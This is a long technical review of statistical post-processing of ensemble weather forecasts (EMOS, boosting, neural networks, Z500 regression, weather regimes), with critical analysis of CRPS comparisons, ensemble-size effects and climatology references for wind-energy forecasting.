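The means of the EMOS and raw ensemble forecasts hardly differ, but EMOS makes a wind above 5 m/s about 13 times as likely. EMOS scores worse than the raw ensemble when the ensemble mean is exactly right and better when it is far off. Fitting EMOS means choosing the four coefficients that minimize the average CRPS over past cases, so an ensemble that often misses by more than its spread leads to larger values of $c$ and $d$.

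The choice of training stations also matters. A local fit uses only the station's own history, so it can account for the effects of a nearby hill or coast, but it has little data. A regional fit pools all stations, which makes the coefficients steadier but the same everywhere. Baran and Lakatos applied both, and a compromise that groups similar stations, to forecasts up to 15 days ahead at 8,726 stations. They compared ECMWF ensembles on 9 km and 36 km grids and found that EMOS considerably reduced the differences between them. Apparently, a finer grid improves the raw forecast largely by removing systematic errors, which a regression can also remove.

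The spread term is less useful at long lead times. Siegert and Stephenson fitted the method to a NASA model's forecasts of tropical Pacific temperature five months ahead. The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error was only 0.19 and not statistically significant, and the fitted coefficient for the spread was practically zero.

### Adding other variables

So far the only predictor is the forecast of the wind itself. One can add others to both equations:

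$$\mu = a_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad \log\sigma = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i .$$

With dozens of candidate variables, fitting all the coefficients at once would overfit. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2016), in *Non-homogeneous boosting for predictor selection in ensemble post-processing*, proposed a method that selects predictors during the fit:

1. Rescale all predictors to the same variance and set their coefficients to zero.
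2. For each past case, calculate how a small change in the location or scale would affect the score.
3. Find the predictor that correlates most strongly with these desired changes, and move its coefficient a small step in the helpful direction.
4. Repeat, and stop before the fit starts to follow random variations in the training data.

Predictors that boosting never selects keep a coefficient of zero. Messner and colleagues tested the method on ECMWF forecasts of daily minimum and maximum temperature at five stations in central Europe and found that the selected variables clearly improved the forecasts.

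Boosting still assumes linear equations. In 2018 Rasp and Lerch replaced them with a neural network that takes the ensemble forecast and any number of other variables as input and returns the location and scale. They trained it to forecast temperature 2 metres above the ground, again by minimizing the CRPS. A single network serves all stations. Each station's local peculiarities are represented by a short list of numbers, which are fitted together with the rest of the network. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) identifies the main disadvantage as the need for more training data, since a larger network has more coefficients.

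Three German studies allow a comparison between methods that use additional variables and EMOS that uses only the predictand's own forecast. Schulz and Lerch used a 20-member ensemble on a 2.8 km grid, with 61 weather variables. They trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and forecast gusts in 2016. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) extends the archive to 2023. It trains on data up to 2020 and tests gust forecasts 12 hours ahead on the later years. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) uses 48-hour ECMWF forecasts of temperature and 10 m wind, with inputs much like those of Rasp and Lerch. The table gives the average CRPS at stations that supplied training data. EMOS is the local version, and the methods in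 the last two columns use additional variables.

| Study | Predictand | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Boosted EMOS | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and Lerch | Gusts, m/s | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Lerch and colleagues | Gusts, m/s | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | – |
| Lakatos | Wind at 10 m, m/s | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lakatos | Temperature, °C | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

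EMOS, which corrects the direct forecast alone, lowers the raw ensemble's CRPS by 13% to 37%. Adding other variables brings a much smaller further gain. Boosting lowers the CRPS of EMOS by 5% to 9%, and the best network lowers it by 8% to 12%. In Schulz and Lerch's data, the raw ensemble's range contained the observed gust only 48% of the time, while a calibrated ensemble of that size would contain it about 90% of the time. EMOS corrected this by widening the interval from 2.9 to 5.9 m/s. The network's interval was narrower, at about 5 m/s, and still calibrated, so the extra variables mainly made the forecasts more precise.

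Not all of these gains come from the added variables. Lakatos fitted plain EMOS for wind to the preceding 60 days but the boosted version to nine years of data, so longer training may explain part of the 5% improvement. The neural networks also allow nonlinear relationships and share information between stations. Schulz and Lerch's results are more reliable because both versions of EMOS had the same five years of data available, although plain EMOS used only the months around the forecast date. A neural network gave the best forecasts at 162 of their 175 stations.

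### Which variables supplied the gain

To see which inputs their networks relied on, Schulz and Lerch shuffled one input at a time, as Höhlein and colleagues did. The gust forecast was by far the most important input. Information about the station came next, especially its identity, its altitude and the average past error of the forecasts there. Among the remaining inputs, the most important were the day of the year, the net sunlight reaching the surface and temperatures near the ground at certain hours. The spread of the gust ensemble had no importance.

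Boosting gave a similar ranking in Lerch and colleagues' data. Gust forecasts had the largest coefficients, followed by vertical air motion for the location parameter and the wind components for the scale parameter. Both studies included the height of the 500 hPa surface as a candidate, but it is not listed among the leading predictors in either. Height could still be relevant. Pressure, wind and height are closely related, so when one is shuffled or left out, the others can supply most of the same information.

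Lerch and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of many variables over squares of 11 by 11 and 21 by 21 grid points around the station, roughly 25 to 60 km across. Adding these averages and their spreads as predictors lowered the CRPS from 0.93 to 0.88, a slightly larger gain than all the other variables had given. The boosting then relied mainly on the neighbourhood averages of the gust forecast itself. Smoothing helped again, this time by reducing the effect of misplaced gusts. About half of the total improvement over EMOS therefore came largely from better use of the direct forecast.

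Additional variables helped most at high-altitude stations and at windy ones, such as those on the coast. At several North Sea stations, however, they did not improve forecasts until Lerch and colleagues added the neighbourhood averages. A grid point next to the coast may lie over water when the station is on land, in which case an average over both is more reliable.

### How a variable helps without being more predictable

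The argument for using Z500 in forecasts weeks ahead is that it stays predictable for longer. Sunlight at the surface is hard to forecast because it depends on clouds, but it improves gust forecasts by indicating the conditions in which the direct forecast goes wrong.

Schulz and Lerch's results show this most clearly around sunset. During the day, the warm ground stirs the air above it, which brings strong wind down from higher levels. When the sun sets, the stirring stops, sometimes abruptly, and the wind near the ground drops. The weather model handles this change poorly. From about 18 hours into the forecast, which is early evening in Germany, its average error grew and its ensemble became too narrow, so the raw CRPS rose. The CRPS of the corrected forecasts fell over the same hours, as it should when the air becomes calmer. Sunlight was an important input to the correction at these times.

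A simplified case shows how much such a variable can contribute. Suppose the wind at a site averages 4 m/s on both clear and cloudy nights, so cloud cover alone is useless for predicting it. The model mixes the air too strongly under a clear sky and forecasts 6 m/s on clear nights and 4 m/s on cloudy ones. If half the nights are clear, the forecasts are 1 m/s too high on average. Subtracting this average error leaves forecasts of 5 m/s on clear nights and 3 m/s on cloudy ones, which are still wrong by 1 m/s every night. A regression that also uses the forecast cloud cover removes the whole error.

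The formula for combining two forecasts gives the same result in terms of correlations. Let the direct forecast have a correlation of 0.8 with the wind. Take a second variable with no correlation with the wind but a correlation of 0.3 with the direct forecast. The best combination then explains

$$0.8^2 + \frac{(0 - 0.8\times 0.3)^2}{1-0.3^2} = 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70$$

of the variance, and the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Whatever the second variable shares with the direct forecast is error, and the regression subtracts it.

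Only MOS, or another method trained on forecasts, can learn this kind of correction. Perfect prognosis is fitted to observations, and because observed cloud and observed wind show no relationship in this case, it would give the cloud forecast no weight. Even a wrong cloud forecast can improve the MOS correction. If the model forecasts a clear sky and therefore mixes the air too strongly, its wind will be too strong whether or not the real sky is clear.

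A correction that ignores the weather situation can make a forecast worse. Schulz and Lerch cite a study of winter storms in which simple EMOS improved gust forecasts on average but made them considerably worse than the raw ensemble under certain conditions. As one remedy, they point to work that lets the correction depend on the large-scale flow, but they leave open whether more complex methods have the same weakness. Z500 could be useful for describing the weather situation, even when the direct forecast is good. Lakatos also found that the benefit depended on the case for wind at stations without training data. Boosted EMOS did particularly well against a basic neural network when the raw ensemble had a large error, whereas the network did better when that error was small and the wind was moderate.

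This kind of correction helps less as lead time increases. Three weeks ahead, the ensemble cannot predict which nights will be clear, so its mean contains little information about when the model's mixing error will occur. Most of the remaining error then comes from the unpredictable flow.

### Machine-learned weather models

Forecasters now apply the same corrections to machine-learned weather models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) states its main finding in its title. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses EMOS as a benchmark for two machine-learned ensembles, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, and for NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with machine learning.

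EMOS also makes comparisons between physical and machine-learned models fairer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two machine-learned models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble before and after EMOS. Raw ensembles are often biased and too narrow at the surface, whereas a machine-learned model has in effect already learned some of the EMOS correction in training. If a machine-learned model outperformed only the raw physical ensemble, this difference alone could explain the result.

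*Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) extends boosted EMOS and the network of Rasp and Lerch to forecast the two components of the wind together, which gives its direction as well as its speed. Direction matters at a site with forest on one side and open water on the other, because the same speed at 10 m can occur with different conditions at the turbine, depending on the wind's direction.

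The assumed shape of the distribution can also cause errors. Sato and Matsuda (2026), in *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors*, started from a network that forecasts a normal distribution for the two wind components, and trained a second network to reshape it. On ECMWF forecasts for 154 sites in north-eastern Japan, this significantly improved all three scores they used. The logarithmic score improved most near zero wind and at higher speeds. These conditions matter for maintenance and storm damage, and a method that performs well on average can still forecast them poorly.

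### What the land surface adds

All the weather variables discussed so far come from a grid. Two sites in the same grid box, one in a forest clearing and the other on a lake shore, have nearly the same grid values, so a regression that uses only these values predicts nearly the same wind for both. Adding Z500 or any other large-scale field does not help distinguish the sites. To predict different winds, the regression needs either past measurements from each site or a description of the ground there.

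A correction fitted to one station's history works well there but does not transfer to other places. In Lakatos's tests, local EMOS gave the best wind forecasts among the methods without extra variables at the stations that supplied its training data. For stations without data, she used the coefficients of the most similar station. The CRPS was then 1.07 m/s, worse than the raw ensemble's 0.97, and it rose to 1.20 with extra variables. Regional EMOS, which cannot adapt to individual sites, reached 0.84 at the same stations, and 0.77 with extra variables. A developer planning a wind farm at a site without measurements should therefore prefer a regional fit.

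Sousa, Tebbutt and colleagues (2026), in *Earth observation embeddings are effective subgrid descriptors for probabilistic weather downscaling*, tested how far a description of the ground can replace local measurements. They trained a neural network to turn ERA5 fields on a 25 km grid into temperature and wind at weather stations in Europe, the United States, East Asia, Southern Africa and Australia. One version also received the station's elevation and its position relative to the surrounding terrain. Another received these plus 16 numbers that summarize a year of radar and optical satellite images of the surrounding 640 metres. They trained the network on data from 2010 to 2020 and tested it on 2022 data from stations left out of training.

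The table shows the average error for wind speed 10 m above the ground over the five regions.

| Method | Mean absolute error, m/s | CRPS, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 wind, interpolated to the station | 1.47 | – |
| Network with terrain | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Network with terrain and a list of 17 surface properties | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Network with terrain and satellite summary | 1.23 | 0.89 |

Compared with terrain alone, the satellite summary lowered the CRPS by 6.2% for wind and 11.5% for temperature. The 17 properties, which included land cover, tree height and soil, gave only about a third of this improvement for wind. When Sousa and colleagues assigned the satellite summaries to the wrong stations, much of the benefit disappeared, so the larger network alone does not explain it.

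The persistent part of the error is the average difference between the interpolated ERA5 value and the measurements at each station. For wind in Europe and the United States, elevation and terrain position explained only 8% of the differences in this error between stations, ERA5's coarse description of the surface explained 16%, and the satellite summary and the list of 17 properties each explained 29%. For temperature, elevation and terrain position explained 32% and the satellite summary 10%. Air temperature depends strongly on altitude, whereas wind near the ground depends more on the trees, buildings and open water around the station. The best descriptions still left about 70% of the persistent wind differences unexplained, and a few years of measurements at the site would reveal those directly.

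The satellite summary also reduced wind errors when the input was a forecast instead of reanalysis. Sousa and colleagues replaced ERA5 with forecasts from Aurora, a machine-learned weather model, for Europe and East Asia. They trained the network on both kinds of input, as in MOS, and gave it the lead time. With reanalysis input, the satellite summary reduced the typical wind error by about 6% to 9% compared with terrain alone. With forecasts three days ahead, the reduction was about 5% to 7%.

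The description of the ground is the same every week, so it remains accurate at any lead time but cannot by itself help distinguish a windy week from a calm one. It mainly corrects the typical wind level at a site and the response to different flows. An operator with a long measurement record already has the typical level in the local climatology, so the description is much more valuable at a new site. In a simulation of a new station network in Norway, the model with satellite data beat interpolated ERA5 before any Norwegian measurements were available. The version with terrain alone had not reached the same accuracy after six years of measurements.

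## Forecast experiments two to six weeks ahead

By week 3 the direct wind forecast has lost most of its skill while the Z500 forecast still has some, so regressing wind on Z500 is most likely to help at this range. Experiments with ECMWF forecasts give the idea modest support. The regressed forecast at best roughly matches the direct forecast, but pooling the two works better than using either alone. The reported gains in probability scores are only a few percent, and a difference in ensemble size alone can produce gains that large.

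### Pooling direct and regressed forecasts

*Statistical Downscaling to Improve the Subseasonal Predictions of Energy-Relevant Surface Variables* tests the idea on ECMWF's live forecasts of U100 and of temperature 2 metres above the ground. Charantonis and colleagues used weekly winter averages over Europe, with data from 1999 to 2016 for training and forecasts from 2016 to 2020 for testing. The hybrid again pools 50 regressed members with the 50 direct ones.

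For U100, Charantonis and colleagues found that the hybrid forecast had a better CRPS than climatology most often, the direct forecast less often and the regressed forecast least often. The hybrid's advantage grew with lead time. Its improvement was significant for wind and temperature over a large part of Europe, and the team attributed it to better reliability and resolution.

The ranking and the growing advantage both fit the theory. However, counting how often a forecast beats climatology does not show by how much. A forecast that beats climatology by 1% in six weeks out of ten scores higher on this measure than one that beats it by 20% in five.

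Pooling is only one way to combine two ensembles. Suppose the direct members are 5, 6 and 7 m/s and the regressed members are 9, 10 and 11 m/s. Pooling keeps all six values, so the hybrid has two separate clusters and a wide spread. A Wasserstein barycenter instead averages the lowest member of each ensemble, then the middle ones, then the highest, which gives 7, 8 and 9 m/s. Charantonis and colleagues compared the two methods on temperature forecasts from ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). Pooling gave the better average CRPS, but the barycenter beat climatology more often. The weight given to each model strongly affected both scores. The researchers proposed using barycenters to combine downscaled forecasts as a next step.

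### Linear regression and a neural network on hindcasts

Tian and colleagues had fitted a linear regression and a convolutional network to ERA5, and they applied each to the ten perturbed members of ECMWF's winter hindcasts. The 2,560 hindcasts started between 1995 and 2021, and they tested the regressions only on winters left out of the fitting. The benchmark for these regressed forecasts was the direct U100 hindcast, calibrated to match the mean and variance of the reanalysis.

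In weeks 1 and 2 the direct forecast was better. The weather model's output still contains a good deal of information about the state of the atmosphere then, and a regression that uses only Z500 discards most of it. The table gives the changes in error relative to the direct forecast from week 3 onwards, averaged over Europe. Negative values are improvements. In the last two rows, Tian and colleagues added random noise to the regressed members to replace the variation that Z500 does not explain.

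| Score and method | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, linear | −0.8% | −0.4% | −0.6% | +0.7% |
| Squared error, network | −0.1% | +0.7% | +1.0% | +1.7% |
| CRPS, linear | +5.1% | +4.8% | +4.6% | +5.0% |
| CRPS, network | +2.5% | +2.8% | +2.9% | +3.1% |
| CRPS, linear with noise | −2.9% | −2.7% | −2.8% | −2.3% |
| CRPS, network with noise | −2.6% | −2.2% | −1.9% | −1.7% |

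The linear regression changes the squared error by less than 1% in either direction. For a typical error of 2 m/s, reducing the squared error by 0.8% lowers the error by less than 0.01 m/s, which is too little to matter to a wind farm operator. Adding the noise changes the regression's CRPS from worse than the direct forecast's to better. The noise barely changes the ensemble mean, so the improvement comes from the spread.

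The differences between methods were larger in some regions than in the European average. In week 3, both regressions had a squared error about 5% lower than the direct forecast in parts of western and south-eastern Europe, but higher in parts of northern Europe. In weeks 4 and 5, the improvements were mainly in France, Spain and eastern Europe. An operator in France therefore has more reason to try regression than one in Norway, although when many regions are compared, some will do well by chance.

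Tian and colleagues report most of these differences as statistically significant, including one of 0.05%. Their test resamples individual hindcasts as if they were independent, but 27 winters contain only about 350 separate weeks, so many of the 2,560 hindcasts cover the same weather. The test therefore underestimates the uncertainty, and the smallest differences in the table may well be noise.

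### Why the network loses its advantage

The network's squared error was 11% lower than the linear regression's with observed heights, but about 1% higher from week 3 onwards with forecast heights. Tian and colleagues explain that unpredictable components increasingly dominate the relationship between forecast height and wind, so a linear approximation captures the remaining signal as well as the network does.

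Averaging a bent relationship over an uncertain forecast shows how this happens. At the earlier example site, where the west-east wind averages 3 m/s, winds of −3, 3 and 9 m/s give speeds of 3, 3 and 9 m/s. A straight line through the first and last points misses the middle one by 3 m/s, so a nonlinear regression could improve on it considerably.

Now suppose the true west-east wind has a standard deviation of 6 m/s and the ensemble mean has a correlation of only 0.25 with it. The ensemble mean then typically differs from 3 m/s by 1.5 m/s, while the members scatter around that mean with a standard deviation of 5.8 m/s. Converting each member to a speed and averaging the speeds gives the following results.

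| Ensemble-mean west-east wind, m/s | Average speed over the members, m/s |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.0 |

A straight line through the outer points now misses the middle one by only about 0.1 m/s. The scatter of the members has smoothed out most of the bend, and the ensemble mean covers too narrow a range to show the rest. More training data would not restore the advantage, because the uncertainty is in the height forecast.

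The network may even do slightly worse because it responds more strongly to height. Its regressed members vary more, so an average over ten of them retains more of their random errors. The stronger response also explains why the network has the better CRPS before the noise is added, since its members are more spread out, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.68 compared with 0.55 for the linear regression. Once both have noise, the linear regression has the better CRPS by 0.3% to 0.9%.

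The network still outperformed the linear regression in the North Sea, where the wind varies most. It remained worse in mountainous areas, as it had been with observed heights. A nonlinear method could therefore still be worth using in a regional application.

### How ensemble size affects the CRPS

The gain of 2% to 3% in CRPS comes from comparing ensembles of different kinds. Tian and colleagues drew 20 noise values for each of the ten regressed members, which made 200 members. They then reduced these to ten quantiles and compared them with ECMWF's ten raw members. Ten quantiles of a large ensemble describe its distribution much better than ten random draws do.

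The size of this effect follows from the formula for the CRPS. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent members and $y$ the observation. An ensemble of $M$ independent members has an expected CRPS of

$$\mathrm{E}|x-y| - \frac12\left(1-\frac1M\right)\mathrm{E}|x-x'| .$$

The factor $1-1/M$ appears because the double sum in the CRPS includes each member's distance to itself, which is zero. In a reliable ensemble the observation behaves like another member, so the two expected distances are equal. Calling this distance $D$ gives

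$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{CRPS}_M] = \frac{D}{2}\left(1+\frac1M\right) .$$

An unlimited ensemble would score $D/2$. Ensembles of 10, 50 and 100 members therefore score 10%, 2% and 1% worse, respectively. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a machine-learned weather model, accordingly treats the correction as small for ensembles of about 50 members.

Ten evenly spaced quantiles avoid most of the handicap. If the forecast distribution is normal and known exactly, representing it by ten quantiles raises the CRPS by 0.7%. But the 200 members only approximate the distribution, because they come from ten height forecasts. In the running example, where height and wind correlate at 0.66 and the height forecast has a correlation of 0.5, this error adds about 2.5%. The total handicap is then about 3%, compared with 10% for the raw members.

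Two equally good forecasting systems would therefore differ by about 6% in CRPS under this comparison, in favour of the regression. The observed gain is less than half of that. The calculation assumes reliable ensembles and normal distributions. The perturbed regression is still somewhat too narrow, which reduces its advantage, but the direct hindcasts are nearly reliable. Their spread-skill ratio approaches 0.92, and a perfectly reliable ensemble of ten would have a ratio between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the variance formula. The reported CRPS gain is thus not evidence that height adds information about the wind.

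Ensemble size affects the squared error too. The mean of ten reliable direct members has a squared error 10% higher than the mean of an unlimited ensemble. In the running example, the increase is only about 4% for the regressed mean, because the regressed mean contains none of the members' random wind residuals. If both forecasts contained equal information, the regression's squared error would have been about 6% lower than the direct forecast's. It was less than 1% lower, which suggests that the direct forecast contains information about the wind that the regression misses.

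### What a fair comparison needs

The usual remedy for unequal ensembles is the fair CRPS, which estimates the score that an unlimited ensemble would get. As *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) sets out, it divides the sum of distances between members by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS} = \frac1M\sum_{m}|x_m-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}|x_m-x_n| .$$

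Tian and colleagues rejected this score because their 200 members are not independent. Members that share a height forecast resemble one another more than members that do not. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) confirms that the correction fails when members depend on one another. *GenCast* (2023) avoids the fair score for a similar reason. Its machine-learned ensemble can be any size, but it has to reuse a limited set of starting states.

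Rejecting the fair score for the 200 members was therefore correct, but it does not make ten quantiles comparable with ten raw members. A simple alternative would be to add one noise value to each regressed member and compare these ten members with the ten direct ones. Averaging the scores over many sets of noise values would keep the result from depending on a single random draw. Another option would be to estimate the score each forecast would have with unlimited members. The standard fair formula applies to the direct members. For the 200 regressed members, the distances could be averaged only over pairs from different height forecasts, since those pairs are independent.

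A forecaster choosing between the two products has a different question, and could give both forecasts the best available treatment. The forecaster would then fit a smooth distribution to the direct members as well, for example with EMOS, and could take ten quantiles from it. EMOS would also draw the forecast towards climatology as the forecast's skill declines. The calibration that Tian and colleagues used matches the mean and variance but does not use the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes, so it is an easier benchmark to beat.

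ECMWF's live forecasts offer a partial check, because they have 50 members. Going from ten to 50 members should lower the CRPS of a reliable direct forecast by about 7%, but that of the perturbed regression by only about 2%. If the regression scored 3% better than the direct forecast on hindcasts, it would then score about 3% worse on live forecasts.

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues repeat their comparison on live forecasts from 128 start dates between 2015 and 2021, and describe the conclusions as consistent with those from the hindcasts. They report that both regressions beat the direct forecast on squared error from week 2 onwards. This goes against the calculation above, by which the direct forecast should do better with 50 members, so it is evidence for the regression. The evidence is weak because the 128 forecasts overlap and cover few independent weeks, and Tian and colleagues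 call the results less representative. They do not mention an advantage over the direct forecast in CRPS.

Ensemble size also affects the comparison between the hybrid forecast, which has 100 members, and the direct forecast, which has 50, but the effect is smaller here. Doubling a reliable ensemble from 50 to 100 members lowers its expected CRPS by about 1%. That is small compared with the skill in week 2, but several weeks ahead the direct wind forecast is only marginally better than climatology, so 1% could be a large part of the total skill. Charantonis and colleagues noticed that their live forecasts had more skill than their hindcasts because the live ensemble was larger.

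Ensemble size alone is unlikely to explain all of the hybrid's advantage. The regressed members lack the variation that Z500 leaves unexplained, unless someone adds it. In the idealized ensemble of the running example, adding 50 such members to 50 direct ones makes the CRPS 0.3% worse, even though it doubles the ensemble size. An improvement in real forecasts therefore suggests that the regression partly corrects faults in the direct forecast. Comparing 25 direct and 25 regressed members with 50 direct ones would show how much of the gain remains at equal size. ECMWF has also run 100 perturbed members every day since June 2023, so forecasters can compare the hybrid with a direct forecast of the same size.

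### Four weather patterns instead of a map

Many energy companies use a much coarser version of the height-to-wind idea. They sort each forecast map into one of a few recurring patterns, called weather regimes, and look up the usual wind or electricity demand for that pattern. *Pattern-based conditioning enhances sub-seasonal prediction skill of European national energy variables* (Bloomfield, Brayshaw and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with forecasts based on the model's own temperature and wind at each grid point.

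They forecast weekly winter electricity demand, and demand minus wind power, for 28 European countries. In place of observations, they used demand and wind power calculated from ERA5, which excluded the influence of power cuts, holidays and other human factors. The hindcasts came from ECMWF, with 11 members, and from NCEP, with 12 members collected over three successive days. Demand depends on temperature, so the results do not test wind forecasts alone.

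The pattern forecast works in four steps:

1. Reduce the weekly Z500 maps over the Atlantic and Europe to 14 principal components, and group them into four regimes. These are the positive and negative phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a high-pressure block over Scandinavia, and a ridge over the Atlantic.
2. For each regime and country, collect the distribution of demand minus wind power in past weeks.
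3. Assign each member of the forecast to the regime that it most resembles.
4. Mix the distributions in proportion to the members. If three members of 11 are in one regime and eight in another, the forecast is three parts of the first distribution and eight parts of the second.

This is the mixture formula from the theory of regressed forecasts, with four possible flows instead of a continuous range. It includes the scatter of the wind within each regime, so the forecast does not have too little spread, as an ordinary regression does. Its weakness is that two quite different maps can belong to the same regime.

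The grid-point forecasts were clearly better at first. For demand minus wind power, the ECMWF forecasts had correlations above 0.8 for days 0 to 6 but only about 0.4 for days 12 to 18. By then the pattern forecasts were about as good. For days 19 to 25, regimes gave significantly higher correlations in central and northern Europe, though every method had low skill.

Comparing correlations from a small ensemble also favours the regimes, because the mean of 11 grid-point forecasts contains random errors that a regime average smooths out. However, Bloomfield and colleagues corrected their probability scores for ensemble size, and the comparison between methods gave a similar result, so the regimes' advantage at longer lead times probably isn't due to ensemble size alone.

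They also tried targeted circulation types, which are patterns designed for the power system. These come from grouping weeks by the energy data of the 28 countries instead of by height, so they are more closely linked to demand and wind power. If the forecaster knew the coming pattern with certainty, the targeted types would give better forecasts than the regimes. For Germany, even those forecasts would not beat the ECMWF grid-point forecast of demand minus wind power until about day 6.

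In the first week, the model assigned about 85% of members to the correct demand type, compared with 75% to the correct regime, but between days 10 and 20 the order reversed. The regimes were the better predictor for days 19 to 25, even though their link to the power system is weaker. This is the same trade-off between $r$ and $\rho$ as with finer patterns of Z500.

*Subseasonal Prediction of Impactful California Winter Weather in a Hybrid Dynamical-Statistical Framework* (Guirguis, Gershunov and colleagues, 2023) also combines model forecasts with statistical relationships, so interest in the approach extends beyond Europe.

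### Knowing when to trust the forecast

Patterns may be more useful for judging a forecast than for making one. Bloomfield and colleagues kept the grid-point forecast only when at least half of the ensemble members agreed on a regime, then measured the skill of those forecasts. An operator can apply this rule because the agreement is known on the day the forecast is issued.

They measured skill with the ranked probability skill score, which grades the probabilities given to below-normal, normal and above-normal outcomes. For the NCEP forecasts, the rule based on regimes gave these results:

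| Forecast days | Forecasts kept | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Nearly all | No significant change |
| 5–11 | 95% | Increase of about 0.2 |
| 12–18 | 72% | Increase to about the level of the first week |

With the targeted types, members agreed less often, and the rule kept only 52% of the forecasts for days 12 to 18. Results for ECMWF were similar.

Higher skill when the members agree is plausible, but the reported increase of 0.2 for days 5 to 11 is too large to come only from removing the 5% of forecasts whose members disagreed about the pattern. Climatology has an average ranked probability score of 0.44, where lower is better and the worst possible score is 2. For the skill of the remaining forecasts to rise by 0.2, the removed ones would need an average score of about 2, so nearly all of them would have had to assign 100% probability to the wrong extreme category. Forecasts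 whose members disagree seldom assign 100% probability to any category. Some other difference between the two sets of scores must have contributed, so the size of the gain needs confirmation.

The rule also leaves the operator without a forecast in some weeks. This may be acceptable for turbine maintenance, which can often wait until the members agree on a calm pattern. A grid operator who has to plan for every week would still need a forecast for the weeks without one.

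### Adding circulation to the wind forecast

Tian and colleagues suggest improving the method by training the regression on hindcasts instead of the reanalysis and including the direct wind forecast among the predictors. Springenberg, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DiffScale*, did something close to this for wind 10 metres above the ground. Their diffusion model, a neural network that generates many plausible detailed maps from a coarse one, learned to turn ECMWF's coarse forecasts into finer fields that match ERA5. It could also correct the forecasts' errors in the process.

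They trained three versions, which received the coarse wind forecast, forecasts of other atmospheric variables, or both. All three also received fixed information about the region. The table gives the CRPS skill score relative to climatology at a third of the finest resolution, for the four longest of six lead-time groups. The second column corresponds to the start of week 3.

| Forecast | Third group | Fourth group | Fifth group | Sixth group |
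|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ECMWF forecast | 0.057 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.021 |
| Wind only | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Other variables only | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Wind and other variables | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

Adding the other variables made no significant difference overall. The version without wind was slightly worse than the others at most lead times. In the last group of lead times, however, both versions with other variables did better than the wind-only version. This would be expected if the large-scale flow stays predictable for longer than the wind.

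The evidence for such a late benefit is weak. The test used 104 forecasts from a single year, and the differences are about 0.02. Springenberg and colleagues also report each version's best score during training, chosen separately for each lead-time group. Choosing the best of many scores on the test data makes every version look better than it would in use, by an amount that can differ between versions.

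All three versions improved on the direct forecast from the fourth group onwards. Much of this improvement was from worse than climatology to roughly as good as climatology. At the finest resolution, the wind-only version scored −0.015 in the fifth group, compared with −0.093 for the direct forecast.

### The choice of climatology

The reference forecast can matter more than the method. Lindas, Goude and Ciais (2025), in *Achieving skilled and reliable daily probabilistic forecasts of wind power*, forecast France's total wind power for each day up to 46 days ahead. They trained a convolutional network on ERA5 weather and actual power production from 2012 to 2022, then applied it to each of the 51 members of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts issued in 2023 and 2024. This is perfect prognosis, but it uses wind itself as a predictor, so it does not test the use of height. It does show how much daily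 information the direct wind forecast still contains at these lead times.

Between days 15 and 46, the raw power forecasts had a CRPS about 45% lower than the climatological reference. EMOS and a similar method, quantile regression, raised the improvement to about 52% and also corrected most of the bias and the lack of spread. Improvements this large are surprising so far beyond the usual limit of skill, and it is even more surprising that they stayed constant for a month.

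The choice of reference explains this. Lindas and colleagues averaged the weather for each date over 30 years and converted this average into a single value of wind power. If power were normally distributed, replacing the climatological average with the full climatological distribution would lower the CRPS by 29%, even without a forecast.

The squared error of the ensemble mean improved by a similar amount, which spread cannot explain. A likely cause is that the climatology was calculated by averaging the weather before converting it to power. Below a turbine's maximum output, power grows roughly with the cube of wind speed. If the wind is 4 m/s on half the days and 8 m/s on the other half, the cubes are 64 and 512, which average 288. The cube of the average wind, 6 m/s, is only 216. A climatology built from average weather therefore underestimates average power by a quarter in this example,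 and any forecast that uses realistic daily weather will beat it.

Lindas and colleagues included a second reference that avoids both problems. For each date, they took the weather from that day and its two neighbours in each of the past 30 years, which gave 90 possible days. They drew 51 of these at random and converted each day's weather into power. Beyond day 15, this ensemble scored about as well as the best corrected forecasts. Only one of the eight correction methods beat it, by at most about a tenth of a percent.

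The corrected forecasts were better calibrated than the ensemble of past weather, which has some practical value. But they could barely distinguish one day from another more than two weeks ahead. An operator who needs to know which day next month will be calm would do about as well with 51 past days drawn from an archive as with the forecast. The small gains found for weekly wind are consistent with this result, because weekly averages are easier to predict.

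## Experiments on restoring the variability that regression removes

An ensemble regressed from Z500 lacks the full range of calm and windy weeks found in an ensemble drawn from past weather, because ordinary regression predicts only the average wind for each Z500 map. Forecasters can restore the missing variation by stretching the regressed values or by adding random noise. Adding noise gives better probabilities, but the noise must have a realistic spatial structure for the ensemble to represent the total wind over a region.

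### Why regressed members are too alike

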